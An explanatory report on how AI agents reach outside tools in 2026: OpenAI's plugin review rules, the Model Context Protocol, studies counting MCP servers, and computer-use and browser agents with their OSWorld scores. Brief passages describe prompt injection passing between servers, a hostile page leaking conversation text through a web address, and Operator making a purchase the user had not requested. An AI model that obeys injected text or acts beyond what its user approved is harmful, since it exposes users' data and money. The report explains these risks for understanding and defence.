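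OpenAI revived the name "plugins" in March 2026, when it began distributing approved apps as plugins for Codex, its programming agent. It later merged its app and plugin collections under that name, according to *In ChatGPT-Codex merge, OpenAI combines apps and plugins, all based on MCP*, by Alpic, a company that hosts such tools. A plugin is now a package that can contain connections to outside services, written instructions called skills, or both. The connections use the Model Context Protocol instead of the special format that plugins used in 2023.

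OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs in favour of these plugins. According to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, personal accounts can no longer create custom GPTs. For Enterprise customers, creation mostly ended on 26 October 2026, and OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December as the standard retirement date.

According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, individuals now install plugins for themselves, while a company's administrator can install one for all staff. ChatGPT then uses installed plugins automatically when they seem relevant, though users can also select one by name.

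### The review rules in 2026

Several of the current rules address problems that researchers found in the earlier stores. OpenAI's developer guidelines, *Plugins*, forbid descriptions that steer the model towards one plugin over others or encourage its use beyond what the user asked for. Expedia's 2023 description would break that rule. The guidelines also ban advertising, passwords and API keys. Developers must request only the data a task needs and verify their identity. OpenAI says it cannot approve unofficial connectors to other companies' services, including software that only passes requests along. That rule might cover a general connector like Zapier, depending on what OpenAI counts as unofficial.

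Developers must also label each tool to show whether it only reads data, whether it can destroy something, and whether it reaches public or external systems. ChatGPT can use these labels to decide when to ask the user for approval. Since June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, users have been able to choose whether connected apps ask every time, before any change, or only before important changes. ChatGPT now handles confirmation instead of the plugin's developer, but it still relies on the developer's labels. If a tool that sends messages is labeled read-only, a user who expects to approve every change may never be asked. OpenAI says wrong or missing labels are a common reason for rejecting a plugin, so reviewers evidently catch some of these errors.

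OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* sets out the review of a plugin that connects to an outside service:

1. The developer uploads the package and connects the server, and automated checks scan both.
2. The developer supplies a test account, a video and eight test cases. In five of them the plugin should do its job, and in the other three it should not act. For a note-taking plugin, one of the three might be a request to transfer $100.
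3. A review team tests the plugin and approves or rejects it.
4. After approval, the developer decides when to publish.

This is far more than a single reviewer could have done for hundreds of plugins in 2023, but it mainly checks that a plugin works as described, and the developer writes the test cases. Some plugins carry an "OpenAI Verified" badge, which OpenAI awards after reviewing their quality, reliability and usefulness. OpenAI warns organisations that the badge does not replace their own privacy and security review.

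OpenAI now also checks plugins after publication. It scans each hosted server daily and keeps new tools unavailable until they are approved. If it holds back a change to an existing tool, the model still receives the old description. Changes that pass the automated checks can go live without another submission. The scan evaluates what the server publishes about its tools, not the code, which still runs on the developer's machines. A developer who changed the code but not the description might therefore escape notice, much as one could have in 2023.

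The rules do not seem to apply equally to every plugin. The guidelines prohibit investment trades and transfers of money or cryptocurrency. Yet OpenAI's help page warns users of a plugin from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, that disconnecting it "does not cancel a submitted trade". OpenAI may have made an exception for a large, regulated partner, which could be reasonable, but the published guidelines do not mention any exception.

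Plugins need review only to be listed in the public directory. Alpic's *How to publish your MCP app on ChatGPT* explains how a developer can test a plugin before submission by pasting the address of an MCP server into ChatGPT. Companies can also share plugins internally through directories that their administrators control. In Enterprise accounts, permission to create plugins with MCP servers is off by default, so an administrator has to turn it on before staff can connect servers this way.

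## The Model Context Protocol: how it works and how fast it grew

The plugins OpenAI launched in 2023 worked only in ChatGPT, so a company that also wanted its service to work with Claude had to build another connection in a different format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives tool builders a common format, so one MCP server can work in every application that supports the protocol.

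The protocol made it easier to connect tools to existing kinds of models, and by February 2026 developers had published more than 170,000 such tools.

### The arithmetic of a shared standard

Suppose there are 10 AI applications and 100 services, and every application needs to reach every service. Without a standard, developers have to write a separate connector for each pair:

10 × 100 = 1,000

If they all use one protocol, each application needs to support it once and each service needs one server:

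10 + 100 = 110

For N applications and M services, MCP reduces the work from N × M pieces of software to N + M, so the reduction grows as more applications and services join. With ten applications, adding a 101st service would take ten connectors without MCP and one server with it. That server could then work in all ten applications, including any whose developers had never heard of the service.

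Samuel Colvin, a volunteer who helps maintain the protocol's Python software, recalled that before the protocol, developers had to build all their tools from scratch for every new agent (*The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025).

The sum is idealised, because few applications need all 100 services and libraries such as LangChain already let programmers reuse some of their work. A service can also have more than one server. Anyone can write one for Google Calendar, for example, so the number of servers can grow much faster than the number of services they connect to.

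### Hosts, clients and servers

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* divides the work between a host, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. It contains the scaffold and manages the connections. For each server, the host creates a client that exchanges messages with that server alone. A host connected to a calendar, a mailbox and a database therefore has three clients.

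An MCP server can be local or remote. A local server is a program on the user's own computer, such as one that reads and changes files there. A remote server runs on somebody else's computer and responds to requests over the internet. Sentry, a company that tracks software errors, runs a remote server for its customers.

A server can offer three things:

- Tools are functions that the model can call, such as one that runs a database query.
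- Resources are data that the application can give the model to read, such as a description of the tables in that database.
- Prompts are ready-made templates for a particular job, such as a set of example queries.

The protocol gives control of prompts, resources and tools to different parties. Model Context Protocol's *Server Features* (2024) describes the first version, in which the user picks the prompts, for example from a menu, and the application picks the resources. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own, based on the user's request. For example, if a user asks for help preparing for a meeting, the model may call a calendar tool that the user never mentioned.

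### From connection to tool call

Suppose a user asks for the weather in San Francisco, and the application has access to a weather server. Under the current version of the protocol, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The user or an administrator adds the server to the host, and the host creates a client for it.
2. The client can send a "server/discover" request. The server replies with the protocol versions it supports and the features it offers.
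3. The client sends a "tools/list" request. The server returns the name, description and input schema of each tool.
4. The host combines the lists from all its servers and gives the model the descriptions.
5. The model produces a tool call that names weather_current and fills in the location.
6. The host picks the matching client, which sends the server a "tools/call" request.
7. The server runs its code and returns the result, in this case 68°F and partly cloudy.
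8. The host adds the result to the model's context, and the model answers the user or calls another tool.

Without some bookkeeping fields, the request in step 6 looks like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "arguments": {
      "units": "imperial",
      "location": "San Francisco"
    },
    "name": "weather_current"
  },
  "id": 7,
  "jsonrpc": "2.0"
}
```

The last line identifies the format as JSON-RPC, an existing convention for calling a procedure in another program. The client uses the number 7 to match the reply to the request.

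Steps 4, 5 and 8 are ordinary function calling. MCP covers how the host learns which tools exist and how it reaches them. The model never handles the protocol's messages, so a model that could already call functions could gain new tools through MCP servers without retraining.

The list of tools can also change while a server is in use. The server can notify subscribed clients, which can then fetch the new list. New tools can appear without the user installing anything.

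### What the protocol leaves to the host

According to the specification, there "SHOULD" always be a human who can deny a tool call, which in technical standards marks a recommendation rather than a requirement. The Model Context Protocol documentation suggests measures such as approval dialogs, logs of past calls, and settings that let users approve safe operations in advance. The developer of each host decides which of these to build, if any. Little has changed in this respect since 2023, when OpenAI advised developers to ask for confirmation but could not force them to.

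The protocol lets server builders choose whether to attach annotations to their tools, which are labels like the ones OpenAI requires for its plugins. Hosts must treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found no annotations on 58.8% of 2,766 tools from a random sample of working servers. A host that asks for approval only before destructive actions therefore needs a rule for unlabeled tools. The cautious choice is to ask for approval before using any of them, but that would mean many requests.

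Under the Model Context Protocol project's design principles, the full conversation stays with the host, and a server should not be able to read it or see into other servers. A weather server, for example, should receive little more than a location.

But results from every server end up in the model's context, so keeping the servers apart does not prevent prompt injection from one server to another. It also does not stop the model from sending a server private details that the server does not need.

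### Adoption and the revision of July 2026

OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors, adopted the protocol in spring 2025. From then on, a single server could supply tools to products built on all three companies' models. The project released a new version of the specification for its first anniversary in November 2025. In December, Anthropic transferred the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation, which manages open-source software that many companies share.

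The next version came out on 28 July 2026 and mainly changed how clients and servers keep track of each other. *MCP 2026-07-28*, a guide on the foundation's website, called it the biggest update since launch (Jaiswal, 2026).

Under the original Model Context Protocol (2024) specification, each client opened one continuing session with its server. The session began with a handshake, in which the two agreed on a protocol version and listed their features, and the server could rely on that exchange for the rest of the session. This design is awkward for a popular service that runs many copies of its server, because every later request has to reach the copy that holds the session.

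The new version of the Model Context Protocol drops both the handshake and the session (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's features, so any copy of the server can answer it. If a server needs to keep track of something, such as a shopping basket, it returns an identifier, which the model includes in its later calls.

Some other changes affect oversight. A server can now more easily pause a call to ask the user for confirmation or a missing detail. It returns a request for input instead of a result, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer. Inian Parameshwaran of Supabase, a database company, said this would let its tools check with the user before running a query that would delete data. Remote requests must also show the tool's name in a header, which a company's network equipment can use to filter calls without opening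 the messages.

The revision broke some existing software, but the older features it marked for removal will keep working for at least twelve months. In a test the following month, Afsar found that 192 of 195 working servers used a version from June 2025. Afsar's test program opened with the old handshake and proposed an older version, which a server that supported both would have accepted, so the result is weak evidence of slow adoption.

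### Stein's census of tools

The most detailed account of what developers built with the protocol comes from Stein, of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Stein started with 73,338 possible servers from GitHub, Smithery (a marketplace for MCP servers) and two widely used lists, then removed duplicates and anything with no GitHub stars. Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check whether each remaining entry was a real MCP server and to extract its tools from the documentation. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

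The same model sorted the tools into perception tools (which read data), reasoning tools (which analyse it) and action tools. It also classed each server as narrow or general-purpose.

Stein asked people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning to label samples without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action, and 72% of the time on whether a server was general-purpose. After correcting for chance agreement, the first classification scored 0.7 and the second 0.3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Stein's findings about action tools are therefore more reliable than those about general-purpose ones.

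To estimate use, Stein collected monthly downloads from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python software. Only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, had download figures.

#### How fast the numbers grew

The number of public tools rose from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, a 36-fold increase. Monthly downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million over the same 13 months. Stein modelled the downloads as exponential growth,

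y = A e^(kt)

where y is the number of downloads in month t, A is the starting level and k is the growth rate. The doubling time is then ln 2 / k. The first and last figures alone give

13 × ln 2 / ln(14 / 0.08) ≈ 1.7 months

or one doubling about every seven and a half weeks. The same calculation for the number of published tools gives about two and a half months. Both series started just after the protocol's release, when almost any growth would look fast, so these rates are a poor guide to what would happen later.

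The tool counts for individual months are also approximate. Stein recorded the tools on older servers in October 2025 and dated them by when the server first appeared, so a server that began with two tools in January and had ten by October would add all ten to the January count. This probably understates the growth, but servers that their owners deleted before Stein looked are missing from the early months, which would make growth look faster than it was.

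#### From reading to acting

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. (Stein's shorter summary for the institute puts the starting share at 24%.) On servers from registered companies, the share rose more, from 21% to 71%. The growth came first from connections to particular programs and later mainly from tools that control a browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. O'Reilly's *MCP in Practice* also found browser tools prominent among the ten servers with the most GitHub stars.

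General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose downloads involved action tools, which let an agent change things. Of the perception tools downloaded, 95% were narrow.

About half of the published tools only read data, 36% were action tools, and 14% were general-purpose. Developers were evidently writing many small lookup tools but repeatedly installing a few powerful ones.

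That pattern affects how much we can infer from the 65%. On npm, 13 servers accounted for 79.3% of all downloads. A download also covers a whole server, so Stein assumed that each one counted as a single use of every tool on it. If a popular browser server has twenty action tools and two that only read, every download adds twenty uses to the action total and two to the read-only total. The action share can rise because one such package becomes popular, and it could shift noticeably if the model had misclassified a few popular servers. The direction of the trend seems right, since browser-control servers did become very popular. But the figure does not mean that 65% of what agents did with these tools changed something.

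#### What the tools were for

Software development and other IT work accounted for two-thirds of the tools and 90% of server downloads. The share was about 80% on Smithery, which also counts uses of remote servers, so npm and PyPI downloads probably overrepresent programmers somewhat. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work, such as managing computer systems. Even in medicine, the tools Stein found helped with jobs like image processing and did not authorise prescriptions.

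Finance was an exception, with more action tools than its high stakes would suggest. The number of servers able to make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many handled cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer can be impossible to reverse. Stein did this part of the work with the Bank of England, which wanted early signs of AI agents making transactions.

#### Tools built with AI help

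The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein looked for traces on GitHub, such as a line crediting an AI agent as co-author, an agent's settings file, or a change made by an AI account. One trace was enough to count a server, so the 62% includes servers that an agent wrote almost entirely and others where it may have fixed one function.

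Stein's method missed a lot of AI use. In a sample of 197 servers, a commercial detector of AI-written text flagged the documentation of 85, but Stein's method had found traces of AI in only 24 of those. The method also probably exaggerates the rise, because agents such as Claude Code add a co-author line automatically, while code pasted from a chatbot in early 2025 left no trace. Some of the increase must come from programmers switching from chatbots to agents. Claude accounted for 69% of the servers with traces.

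Even so, most new servers by early 2026 showed some AI involvement. If an agent can write a server in an afternoon, the number of servers could grow without depending much on how many programmers have time to build them. Stein also considers the possibility that agents will become good enough to write a tool whenever they need one and then throw it away. Public lists would then matter less, and their entry counts would be a poor measure of what agents can do.

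#### The Google Calendar case

On 5 December 2024, at most a few weeks after the protocol's release, an independent developer published an unofficial server on GitHub that people could install to let Claude and other assistants create and manage Google Calendar events. Anthropic added its own Google Calendar connection to Claude's web application about four months later, in April 2025. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August, about eight months after the unofficial server.

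A server for Coinbase's cryptocurrency wallet followed a similar course. It appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and an official version came in April.

Stein presents the calendar server as evidence that public code can give early warning of what large companies will offer. The server also shows that an AI developer's own list of connections can lag well behind what its models can reach. Stein does not report how many people used the server, though, and installing it took some technical skill at the time. The official connections probably brought calendar access to far more people.

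#### What downloads leave out

Download counts measure how often people or automated processes install a package, rather than how often they use it. An agent that sets up a new virtual machine every morning can add a download each day, while a person may install a server once and call it thousands of times. Ready-made connections inside Claude or ChatGPT, and remote servers generally, may need no download. Stein therefore warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. The study also omits private tools inside companies, so it gives a lower bound on what agents could do.

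Official servers, from registered companies such as PayPal, Stripe and GitHub, accounted for 45 million of the 78 million downloads but fewer than 5% of the tools. Most downloads were therefore not of hobbyists' code, although it makes up a much larger share of the published tools. An official server is still usually a third-party tool to the model's developer. PayPal, for example, knows its own payment system well but did not test the model that calls it.

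### Why published server counts differ

Marketplaces for MCP servers advertise very different totals. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao et al., 2025) compared six marketplaces, whose listings ranged from 1,560 servers on Cursor Directory to 15,704 on MCP.so.

A 14-day collection found 17,630 entries for listed MCP projects. Filters then removed more than half of them as abandoned or of little value. These were inactive copies of other projects, placeholders and entries with no working code. The remaining 8,401 consisted of 8,060 servers and 341 applications that connect to them. On MCP Market, only 26.4% of the server records passed the filters.

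About 42% of the projects appeared in more than one marketplace, so adding up the advertised totals would count many of them more than once. But no marketplace listed every project, and only 6.9% of projects appeared in four or more.

Guo and colleagues reported that 21.9% of the valid servers had been inactive for over a year, which is hard to interpret because the protocol was barely a year old. Some of these may have been older projects that had little to do with MCP, in which case even the filtered count is too high.

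The official registry, a public list from which applications can find and install servers, gives a more consistent series of counts. Its earliest entries date from September 2025. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) used regular snapshots to reconstruct its growth from 3,510 active servers on 30 April 2026 to 18,966 on 28 July. Afsar counted 16,548 on 14 July and 24,135 on 22 August, an average gain of about 195 a day. Some of this growth may come from existing servers that their owners had only just listed. In February, the registry was still about a tenth the size of Smithery.

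Even within one registry, the total depends on whether servers or version records are counted. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) covers an August 2026 snapshot with 21,643 servers but 72,606 version records, because the registry keeps an entry for each version a developer publishes. Counting every record as a server would more than triple the total.

| Count | Date | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
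| 8,060 | 2025 | Valid servers across six marketplaces (Guo and colleagues) |
| 19,388 | February 2026 | Servers with at least one star and documented tools, mostly from GitHub (Stein) |
| 18,966 | 28 July 2026 | Active servers in the official registry (Bharti) |
| 24,135 | 22 August 2026 | All servers in the official registry (Afsar) |

The totals in the table cover different sets of servers, so they do not show one population growing over time. Stein's total is slightly higher than Bharti's from five months later because Stein searched all of GitHub, which has many servers that are not in the registry.

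### How many of the servers run

A model can't use a listed server that doesn't start. Afsar drew 400 local servers at random from one part of the official registry and tried to launch each once, without making repairs or supplying credentials. 195 completed the opening handshake, 150 failed to start or connect, 53 needed credentials, and 2 were no longer available.

The success rate of 48.8% is a minimum, because servers that required credentials may well work for users who have them, and some of the others might have succeeded on a second attempt. But the same test on 24 well-known servers succeeded two-thirds of the time, so studies of popular servers give too favourable a picture of the rest. Stein counted tools from documentation without running them, so some of the 177,436 presumably belong to servers that no longer work.

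*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that remote servers did no better, with only 76 of 179 listed addresses accepting a connection. The sample deliberately mixed popular servers with obscure ones, so the result is not an estimate for all remote servers. Whether remote servers work matters more than it used to, because servers available only remotely rose from 42.6% to 49.7% of the official registry between July and August 2026, overtaking those that users install on their own machines. Download counts miss these remote-only servers and therefore cover a shrinking part of the ecosystem.

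The servers that started in Afsar's test offered a median of eight tools, and the largest offered 300. So a few connections can give a model dozens or hundreds of tools.

### Use of the protocol in 2026

Several figures from 2026 come from organisations that promote the protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of MCP software development kits at more than 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. These kits are ready-made code for building servers and the applications that use them. The total is far larger than Stein's 14 million because the two figures count different things. A kit can be downloaded automatically when somebody installs a program that depends on it, even if that program never calls a tool.

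Actual tool calls are a better measure. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that by August 2026, ChatGPT users were generating 98 times as many MCP calls as in January, and that the number more than doubled in August alone. The foundation did not publish the number of calls, so the January level could have been very low. OpenAI was also making connected tools easier to find in ChatGPT at the time.

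Calls can grow faster than the number of people using tools, because one request often triggers several calls. To prepare someone for a meeting, ChatGPT might check a calendar, search Slack messages and emails, and open documents in Google Drive. The foundation did give an absolute figure for one smaller company, the email service Resend, whose MCP calls doubled between July and August to more than a million a month.

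## Computer use and browser agents: acting through the screen

Computer use lets a model work through the same screen, mouse and keyboard that a person would use, so it doesn't depend on somebody having written an MCP server. Anthropic released computer use on 22 October 2024, about a month before MCP, together with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called the feature experimental and offered it to developers as a public beta.

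### From screenshot to click

Computer use runs on the same loop as function calling, with one tool that accepts very general inputs. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a user who wants a picture of a cat saved to the desktop. The task might run as follows:

1. The scaffold sends the model the request and a description of the computer tool, including the screen's width and height in pixels.
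2. The model calls the tool to request a screenshot, and the scaffold returns one.
3. The model locates the web browser's icon in the picture and produces a tool call for a click at that position.
4. The scaffold carries out the click and, when the model requests it, returns a new screenshot showing an open browser window.
5. The model continues with clicks, keystrokes and further screenshots until the picture is on the desktop, then writes a reply.

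The input for a click looks like this:

```json
{
  "action": "left_click",
  "coordinate": [512, 384]
}
```

A tool call to click at (512, 384) clicks the centre of a screen 1,024 pixels wide and 768 high. The call doesn't include what is at that point, which could be an empty patch of desktop or a button that sends a payment. A developer can block a send_email tool by name, but to judge a click, the developer's software has to work out what was on the screen at that moment.

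Getting the cursor coordinates right was a large part of the research. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, Claude counts how many pixels the cursor has to move, and it had trouble giving mouse commands until it was trained to count them accurately. Anthropic trained it on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and kept it off the internet for safety. The researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software.

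The first version was slow and made odd mistakes. While Anthropic was recording its demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a screen recording and lost the footage. In another demonstration, it left a coding task to look through photos of Yellowstone National Park. Because the model received separate screenshots instead of continuous video, it could miss brief notifications. It also had difficulty scrolling and dragging. A version of the tool dated January 2025 added dedicated commands for both, which worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later models.

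The tool's schema is built into the model, so developers cannot change it. Computer use therefore arrived with new weights, as OpenAI's function calling did in June 2023, and Anthropic could test the model and the tool together before release. Anthropic concluded that the upgraded model needed no stricter safety level than before, but it could not test the model with every program and website that customers might later use it with.

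### Fitting the model to existing software

Anthropic wrote that developers had previously made tools to suit the model and could now "make the model fit the tools." For a plugin or an MCP server, somebody has to decide what the model may request and write a description of it. With computer use, the model can work with an old accounting program that has no API, or a government website that wasn't designed for AI agents. The owners don't have to offer an interface for the model, agree to its use or even know about it, although a website can still try to block automated visitors.

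Acting through the screen also removes a point at which somebody could review the connection. OpenAI can reject an unofficial connector to another company's service when a developer submits it to the plugin directory, but an agent that opens the same service in a browser has no connector to submit. The service also doesn't appear in a registry, so counts of MCP servers miss this growth. Like a shell command, the single tool-list entry "computer" can cover anything from a calculator to a logged-in bank account.

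By the launch, companies including Asana, Canva, DoorDash and Replit had begun trying computer use on tasks that took dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps. Replit, which makes software for building apps, was using it to check apps while its own agent built them. Two years later, OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra in much the same terms. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) explained that developers no longer need a dedicated connection for each application the model uses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* shows tasks such as completing a US tax form and arranging an appointment at a motor vehicle office.

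Dedicated tools still have advantages. A calendar tool can return a week's appointments in one call, while a screen-based agent might need several clicks and screenshots to find them. A developer can also give a calendar tool read-only access. Many systems use both approaches, and Anthropic's sample code included computer use alongside a command-line tool and a text editor.

Narrow limits are harder to impose on the computer tool itself. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* lists large-scale account creation among the misuse risks that testers identified before the launch. The tool had no separate "create account" function that Anthropic could leave out, so the company built classifiers, which are programs that flag suspicious activity. With a US election two weeks away, it also steered the model away from tasks such as posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing with government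 websites. In September 2025, Anthropic's documentation still listed limits on creating accounts and posting on social platforms.

Anthropic also advised developers to run computer use on a separate virtual machine with few privileges, withhold login details, allow only approved websites and have a person confirm important decisions. This is sensible advice, but following all of it would rule out many of the tasks people want an agent to do, such as reorganising a calendar that requires a login. In the same documentation, Anthropic explained how to give the model a username and password, and warned that doing so made a prompt injection more dangerous.

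### OSWorld and the early scores

The usual test of computer use is OSWorld, which XLANG Lab first released in April 2024. It has 369 tasks, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*. In each task, an agent works on a real desktop with ordinary applications, and a program then checks whether the agent left the computer in the correct state.

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% of the tasks when it had 15 steps for each, almost twice the score of the next-best system that worked from screenshots alone. With 50 steps, it completed 22%. Humans completed about 72%. Anthropic broke the results down by type of task:

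| Type of task | Claude, 15 steps | Claude, 50 steps | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 54.2% | 41.7% | 75.0% |
| Office software | 7.7% | 17.9% | 71.8% |
| Daily use | 16.7% | 24.4% | 70.5% |
| Professional software | 24.5% | 40.8% | 73.5% |
| Several applications together | 7.9% | 10.9% | 73.3% |
| All tasks | 14.9% | 22.0% | 72.4% |

Claude did best at changing operating system settings and worst at office work and tasks that involved several applications. The fall in the first row probably means little, since the margins of error were about 20 percentage points either way. Anthropic raised the overall score by about half, from 14.9% to 22%, by allowing more steps and improving the instructions, without changing the model's weights.

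### How the scores rose

In July 2025 XLANG Lab released a revised version, which it announced in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Its team runs the official tests itself under common settings. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the results, which rose quickly:

| Date of result | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 31.3% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
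| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

The first two systems had 50 steps for each task and the others had 100. Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 42.9% with 15 steps to 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. But Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower with 100 steps than with 50.

In December 2025, the company Simular became the first to beat the human figure of 72.36%, scoring 72.6% with a system that used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 and could make ten attempts at a task. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had scored 73.1% without extra attempts or a special framework. The human figure comes from the original OSWorld, so comparisons with scores on the revised test are approximate. The highest score on Yutori's August list was 90.2%, achieved by a framework from the company Intelligence Indeed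 that could also act by writing code.

The list also suggests how much the scaffold contributes. With 100 steps, OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% on its own and 56.0% in a framework built by Simular. Salesforce and the University of Hong Kong paired o3 with a second, smaller model and scored 51.0%. A test of o3 alone would therefore have badly underestimated what other developers could get it to do on a computer, although some of the gap comes from the additional models in such frameworks rather than from hidden ability in o3.

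### A harder test and the late-2026 results

OSWorld tasks take a person a median of about two minutes each and rarely involve more than one or two applications. XLANG Lab and its collaborators thought high scores on this test overstated progress, so they built a longer one, described in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each.

In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It follows a PDF tutorial, finds the right amount among messy receipts and traces the order through an email account and a bank website. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the agent should do. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to ask. A program simulates the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

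The best agent in the June 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. The same model had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. It did better on a second measure, partial credit, where it scored 54.8%. Each task has an average of about 27 checkpoints, and partial credit rewards an agent for those it passes. Full completion requires all of them, which is far more demanding. If an agent had a 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, and the chances were independent, it would complete only

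0.95²⁷ ≈ 25%

of the tasks. In practice failures cluster, so the two measures do not follow this formula closely, but the example shows how a high partial score can go with a low completion rate.

The agents forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during a task, skipped checks and guessed when they should have asked the user. Clicking was no longer their main difficulty. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. Guessing is especially concerning when an agent has access to real accounts, because a confirmation step helps only if the agent recognises that the user should make the decision.

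Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), has the highest recent score on OSWorld 2.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 89.3% for the model, compared with 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison does not include GPT-6.2 Astra, whose improved computer use OpenAI advertises in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

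The 89.3% is not comparable to the 2024 human score of 72%, because it is a partial-credit score on different tasks, limited to a subset that can run offline. The rate of full completion is probably much lower. Steel.dev, which tracks results on OSWorld 2.0, lists the earlier Fable 5.1 at 77.9% for partial credit and 41.7% for full completion, in a run for which Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading. The highest completion rate that Steel.dev accepts as comparable is 32.0%, from Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

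Speed and cost have also limited what people can do with these agents. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while OpenAI's previous model took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. Steel.dev puts a full run with Claude Opus 4.7 at about $3,870, or roughly $36 a task. Simular reported $15.70 a task for its own agent. A company might pay that much to automate an hour and a half of office work, but few people would pay it for a small task such as comparing train times.

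Nearly all of these tests measure only the final state of the computer. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) instead scored more than 2,800 intermediate goals across about 300 tasks. Claude Opus 5 reached 75.7% on this measure, compared with 83.4% on the ordinary test. Agents made clicking mistakes and took actions unrelated to the current goal. An irrelevant click does no damage in a test environment, but in a real email account it might archive a message or send an unfinished draft. A check of the final state would detect this only if its designer had thought to include it.

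Most of this improvement came with new models, which developers normally test before release. With MCP, by contrast, outsiders can add tools to the same model every day. The set of programs and accounts a computer-use model can reach still keeps changing after release, and browser agents have enlarged that set for ordinary users.

### The limits of the 2023 browser

A browser agent works on websites through screenshots, the page's text and code, or both. Unlike most other tools, it reads pages written by strangers, often while logged in to its user's accounts. A shopping agent might read an anonymous customer's product review while it has access to the user's saved address and payment card.

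The web browser that OpenAI announced with its plugins in March 2023 avoided most of this. It worked with text and could make only GET requests, which browsers normally use to fetch pages. It could not submit forms, so it could read about a flight but not book one. OpenAI ran the browser in an isolated service and sent searches through Microsoft's Bing, which filtered out some problematic content.

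Websites could also block the browser. It identified itself as "ChatGPT-User" and obeyed robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a site that automated visitors should avoid. If a page was off limits, the user might see a message that the click had failed.

OpenAI said that the restriction to GET requests reduced some safety risks but did not eliminate them. Information can still leak through a web address. If a hostile page gets a model to open an address that contains part of the user's conversation, the owner of that address receives the text, even though the model has only fetched a page. Still, an attacker could not have used this browser to buy something or change a password through a form.

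### From reading pages to using accounts

OpenAI released Operator to some US subscribers in January 2025, lifting an earlier restriction on submitting forms. Operator could click, type and submit forms in a browser that ran on OpenAI's computers. Users took control to enter passwords or payment details. OpenAI had also trained the model to ask before placing an order, but this safeguard failed when Operator made a purchase the user had not requested. In July 2025 OpenAI brought the same abilities into ChatGPT agent, which combined a browser with a command line and connections to services such as email.

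Other companies put agents into the browser on the user's own machine. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, launched a browser called Comet in July 2025. In August, Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome, an extension for Google's browser, with 1,000 subscribers. Google started adding its Gemini model to Chrome for US users in September, at first mainly to answer questions about open pages. OpenAI followed in October with its own browser, Atlas, which has an agent mode.

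Running the agent in the user's own browser saves logging in again, but it can also give the agent access to every site where the user is still logged in, including sites unrelated to the task. Operator started with a separate browser, where the user had to log in to each account. That took longer, but the user chose each account the agent could use. Atlas offers a compromise, a logged-out mode in which the agent cannot use the accounts open in the browser.

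The confirmation rules in these products were broadly similar. In the Claude for Chrome trial, users could grant or withdraw access to individual websites, and Claude asked before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked whole categories of sites, including financial services. Atlas paused on certain sensitive sites, such as bank websites, to make sure the user was watching.

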